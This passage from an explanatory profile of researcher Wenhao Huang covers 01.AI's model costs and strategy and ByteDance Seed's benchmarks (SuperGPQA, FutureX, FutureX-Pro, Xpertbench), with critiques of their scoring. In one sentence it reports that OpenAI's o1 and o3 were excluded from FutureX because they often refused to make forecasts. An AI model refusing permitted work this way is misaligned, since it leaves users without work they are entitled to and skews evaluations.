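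Lee nevertheless claimed that 01.AI had cut its lag behind the American leaders from between seven and ten years to about six months. He based this on the leaderboard, where almost every model ranked above Yi-Large had come out in 2024 and Yi-Large beat everything released before November 2023. This is a fair way to compare public products, but a laboratory may finish a model months before releasing it, so the gap in what the companies could build was probably wider.

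Huang disputed his employer's claim that 01.AI had once been seven to ten years behind, but he agreed that it was now close. He expected the gap to keep shrinking if the company continued on the same path.

Huang advised laboratories with few AI chips to design algorithms and infrastructure together. A chip sits idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, so a team that plans the model around its hardware can get more training from the same machines. Huang said 01.AI made good use of its compute this way, and that everyone on the team combined skills in engineering, infrastructure and algorithms. Lee similarly spoke of getting more value out of each chip.

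Such savings can make up for only part of a gap in computing power. If 01.AI got twice as much useful work from each chip as a rival with twenty times its computing power, the rival could still do ten times as much. Large companies can also hire good infrastructure engineers, so the advantage may not last. Efficiency can keep a small laboratory close behind larger ones for some time, especially when it can learn from their published work, but it gives little reason to expect the small laboratory to overtake them.

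### 01.AI's retreat from the largest models

01.AI released its next flagship, Yi-Lightning, in October 2024, two months after Huang left. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reports that the model ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, ahead of the May version of GPT-4o. At the launch, Lee denied that 01.AI was among the Chinese start-ups said to be giving up pretraining and promised that it would "never abandon pre-training".

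Lee said Yi-Lightning cost about 3 million dollars to train on 2,000 GPUs. That is plausible for a single run, since at a rental price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour it would pay for 1.5 million GPU-hours, or about a month on 2,000 chips. Yi-Lightning's mixture-of-experts design also helped keep the cost down. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so training takes much less compute than its full size would suggest.

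But the 3 million dollars covers only the final training run and leaves out the small experiments, failed attempts, data work and salaries. If each of the 100 or so people Lee mentioned in May cost the company 100,000 dollars a year, wages alone would come to about 10 million dollars a year, over three times the cost of the run. The low figure is good evidence of efficient training, but a competitor starting from nothing could not have built Yi-Lightning for that amount.

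Three months after the promise, according to LongPort, 01.AI gave up training very large models, the most expensive kind of pretraining. It would instead make faster, cheaper models of moderate size and build profitable applications on them. Lee pointed out that Chinese companies had limited access to chips and raised far less money than comparable American ones. 01.AI also partnered with Alibaba Cloud, and the two companies set up a joint laboratory for industrial language models.

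This was consistent with the literal wording of the October promise, since training a medium-sized model also begins with pretraining. But it ended the plan Huang had described in May 2024, when he said 01.AI would always pursue larger models.

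## What has he said and published about reasoning models and how to test them?

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer a question. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, four months after the press call in which Huang described 01.AI's methods. Since then he has given no readily available interview or talk on reasoning models, or on agents, which use tools such as web search to complete a task in several steps. He has also made no known public statement on AI safety, risk or regulation.

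His papers are the better source, because many of them present tests for such models. "Wenhao Huang" is a common name, but the affiliations fit. *SuperGPQA* (2025) lists him as a corresponding author at ByteDance, and the forecasting paper *FutureX* (2025) and its sequel, *FutureX-Pro* (2026), give his ByteDance e-mail address for correspondence. The conference version of *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists him last of 32 authors, a place that usually goes to a senior researcher. He therefore probably had a leading role in these projects.

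His name also appears in *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) and in the alphabetical contributor list in *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). Neither list shows what he did.

### How Seed trains reasoning models

ByteDance Seed wants to find the limits of long reasoning by scaling up both the model and the compute it spends on each answer, and hopes to solve problems that people can't yet solve. The team also wants to give models a memory that lets them learn while in use, for example by reading an algorithms textbook and then writing code. These are the team's aims and may not be Huang's own.

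ByteDance Seed trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Seed's *ByteDance's Latest Thinking Model, Seed-Thinking-v1.5 Technical Details Disclosed* (2025) describes two kinds of reward. For mathematics and other tasks with verifiable answers, an automatic verifier checks whether the model's answer is correct. For creative writing, the system compares pairs of answers.

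A question with a checkable answer can therefore be used to test a model or to train it. If a laboratory finds a weakness with one set of questions, it can train the model on a separate set of the same kind and then test it again. The people who choose the tests thus have some influence over what the model learns.

Tests that a model fails are the most useful for comparing training methods. *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* (2025) reports a score of 86.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, so the next model could gain at most 13.3 points. As scores approach the maximum, the test becomes saturated, meaning that the remaining differences between good models are too small to distinguish from luck or errors in the answer key. The laboratory then can't use it to decide which of two training methods works better.

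### Exam questions in 285 subjects

Earlier exams for language models concentrated on popular fields such as physics and law. *SuperGPQA* also covers neglected ones, such as agriculture and light industry. It has 26,529 graduate-level questions in 285 subjects, with at least 50 in each. The questions have nearly ten options on average, so guessing scores about 10 percent instead of the usual 25.

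The large number of questions also makes the scores more precise. For a model that answers 60 percent correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 0.3 points, compared with about 2.3 points on GPQA, an earlier test with 448 questions.

Experts with a doctorate or working towards one chose the sources, preferably textbooks. Students, mainly from leading Chinese universities, translated the questions into English where necessary, turned them into multiple-choice form and added wrong options. Software then removed badly formatted questions, and seven language models helped identify suspicious ones. Experts re-examined these with full web access, spending more than half an hour on each. Finally, the team cut down the number of questions that models answered easily.

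During this work, the team found that some annotators had trusted exercise websites whose answers were wrong. Correcting the errors took a lot of time and money. Models such as GPT-4o often gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same faulty working, which suggests that the models had memorised leaked answers.

The team treated a question as suspicious when several models chose the same wrong option. If two models each guessed at random among nine wrong options, they would agree only a ninth of the time. Agreement doesn't prove a leak, because one option may be especially tempting or the answer key may be wrong, so an expert still had to review the question.

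DeepSeek-R1 had the best score when the test was released, 61.82 percent. 01.AI's Yi-Lightning, which came out three months before DeepSeek-R1, scored between 31 and 43 percent in each of the test's 13 broad disciplines.

The detailed results are more useful to a developer than the ranking. Post-training raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 32.14 percent to 47.40 percent. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro beat OpenAI's o3-mini on easy and medium questions but did significantly worse on hard ones, which suggests ByteDance had more to gain from better reasoning than from more facts. The company announced its reasoning model two months later, although work on that model must have begun before the test came out.

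The paper's conclusion that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was better than Doubao at exploiting repeated attempts is less convincing. The team counted a question as solved if any of up to 32 attempts was correct, and by this measure Qwen overtook Doubao after about 24. But with ten options, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 0.97). Qwen may simply have varied its guesses more. When the team scored each model's most frequent answer instead, Doubao stayed well ahead, at 55 to 57 percent against roughly 40 to 45.

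The test may also favour Chinese models. The team acknowledges translating a considerable share of the material from Chinese textbooks, and suggests that this partly explains the strong results of Qwen and Doubao. Comparisons of Chinese and American models on this test need some caution.

### Forecasts of real events

Any fixed set of test questions can leak into the training data of later models. *FutureX* avoids this by asking agents about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data.

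The team started with 2,008 websites and kept 195, including news sites, prediction markets, government statistics and entertainment charts. Software generates about 500 questions a week from them, varying details such as the date, the company or the place in a ranking. Agents have up to 30 minutes per question. The software stores their forecasts, collects the real outcomes afterwards and calculates the scores.

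The team cut the number of yes-or-no questions from 193 to 36 in one week, because guessing gets half of them right. Harder questions count for more in the overall score.

| Tier | Weight | Type of question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | Choose one of a few options | Will the price of Ethereum rise or fall on a given day? |
| Wide Search | 20% | Choose from many options | Who will win the mountains jersey in the Tour de France? |
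| Deep Search | 30% | Open question about something fairly stable | Which films will be in a website's top ten? |
| Super Agent | 40% | Open question about something volatile | How much will investors buy through the Shanghai–Hong Kong Stock Connect? |

For a numerical forecast Ŷ of an outcome Y, the score is

max(0, 1 − ((Y − Ŷ)/σ)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days. If σ is 2, a forecast that misses by 1 earns 0.75, and one that misses by 2 or more earns nothing.

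In the first published results, for 20 July to 3 August 2025, xAI's Grok-4 came first among 25 models and agents. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed1.6-Thinking beat several search agents on the two easier tiers without using the web. Search clearly helped on the third tier, but on the fourth even the strongest models often scored zero. A developer could conclude that the easier questions mostly tested what a model had learned in training, and that an agent needed better search to improve on the harder ones.

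Testing agents on past events is quicker but brings back the problem of leaks, because a web search may return pages written after the event. A developer can instead give every model the same evidence, collected in advance. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) points out that this allows a controlled comparison of reasoning but prevents agents from searching for themselves.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) criticises live forecasting tests because developers must wait days or weeks to learn whether a change has improved their system. The FutureX team chose a one-week window as a compromise and argued that the delay usefully prevents developers from repeatedly adjusting a model to recent scores. That helps keep a public ranking reliable, but the delay is a serious problem for a laboratory that has to choose between two training runs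 this week.

Missing forecasts are another weakness. An agent that fails to answer on the day can't do so later, so the models end up with slightly different sets of questions. The team simulated the effect by randomly removing up to 20 percent of the questions, 20,000 times, and found that the scores became only slightly less stable. But models don't always skip questions at random. The team left out OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they frequently refused to make predictions. A model that skipped only the hardest questions could gain an advantage that this simulation wouldn't capture.

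MiroMind, an open-source AI developer, announced that its agent had risen in the ranking soon after the launch, from sixth place in August to first in September. The test was still running in March 2026, when *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) used that month's official scorer, with the same four weights.

Researchers have also begun to train agents on such questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) turns live forecasting into a reinforcement learning environment in which real outcomes supply the rewards. Agents still cannot know the answers in advance, but they can practise the format, so higher scores may partly reflect familiarity with this kind of question and overstate how well an agent would forecast other things.

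### Share prices and sales

*FutureX-Pro* extends the method to finance, retail, public health and natural disasters. The finance test covers 150 large American and Chinese companies. A forecast starts at 100 points and loses 20 for each percentage point of error, so an error of 5 percent or more scores zero. In autumn 2025, GPT-5-high had the highest average for single-day values, 46.37, and no model averaged above 50. The team took the low scores as a sign that the task is difficult.

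A forecaster who always predicted that a share's price would stay the same would earn about 43 points on average for forecasts a week ahead and about 70 for forecasts a day ahead, assuming an annual volatility of 30 percent and normally distributed price changes. GPT-5-high may therefore have done little better than this, or even worse, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were.

The retail test asks for the sales of 240 products on the shopping site Temu. In one version the agent gives several possible values v_i with probabilities p_i, and its score is the weighted average

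Σ p_i × S(v_i, y)

where S measures how close each value is to the actual sales y. Most models scored higher this way than when they had to name one number, and the team concluded that they were good at judging their own uncertainty.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion. If a model's estimates give the value 551 an average score of 0.7 and 550 an average score of 0.6, splitting its confidence equally between them gives an expected score of 0.65, while putting it all on 551 gives 0.7. The rule rewards overconfidence, so a high score is not evidence that a model's stated probabilities match its actual confidence.

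### Professional work without a single right answer

*Xpertbench*, which ByteDance Seed published in April 2026 while Huang ran model evaluation there, moves further away from exams. It argues that even difficult exam questions reduce expert work to one correct answer, whereas lawyers and doctors often have to deal with incomplete information and conflicting requirements.

More than 1,000 professionals and researchers contributed 1,346 tasks from their own work in seven fields, including finance, law, education and healthcare. Most tasks have a checklist of 15 to 40 yes-or-no points, which the experts weighted by importance. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the checklists, experts rewrote them, and at least one other expert reviewed the result.

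The best of 12 models scored 66 percent, and the average was about 55. Scores varied widely by field. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 84.65 percent in finance but 42.84 in science and engineering. The team also looked at why models failed. Some kept browsing until irrelevant material disrupted the analysis. Others made an early conceptual mistake that made their later work wrong. Developers can use these findings, for example by rewarding an agent for stopping its search in time or for checking its assumptions before it continues.

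Having experts grade every answer would be slow and expensive, so a language model applies the checklists. Such models may give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. To reduce this bias, the team uses a method called ShotJudge, which shows the model examples that experts have already graded. This should bring its grades closer to professional standards, but some bias could remain, especially since language models also wrote the first drafts of the checklists.

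The team also deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for models at the time, so an average of 55 percent doesn't mean that models could do about half of a professional's work. The figure describes the models available in spring 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken.
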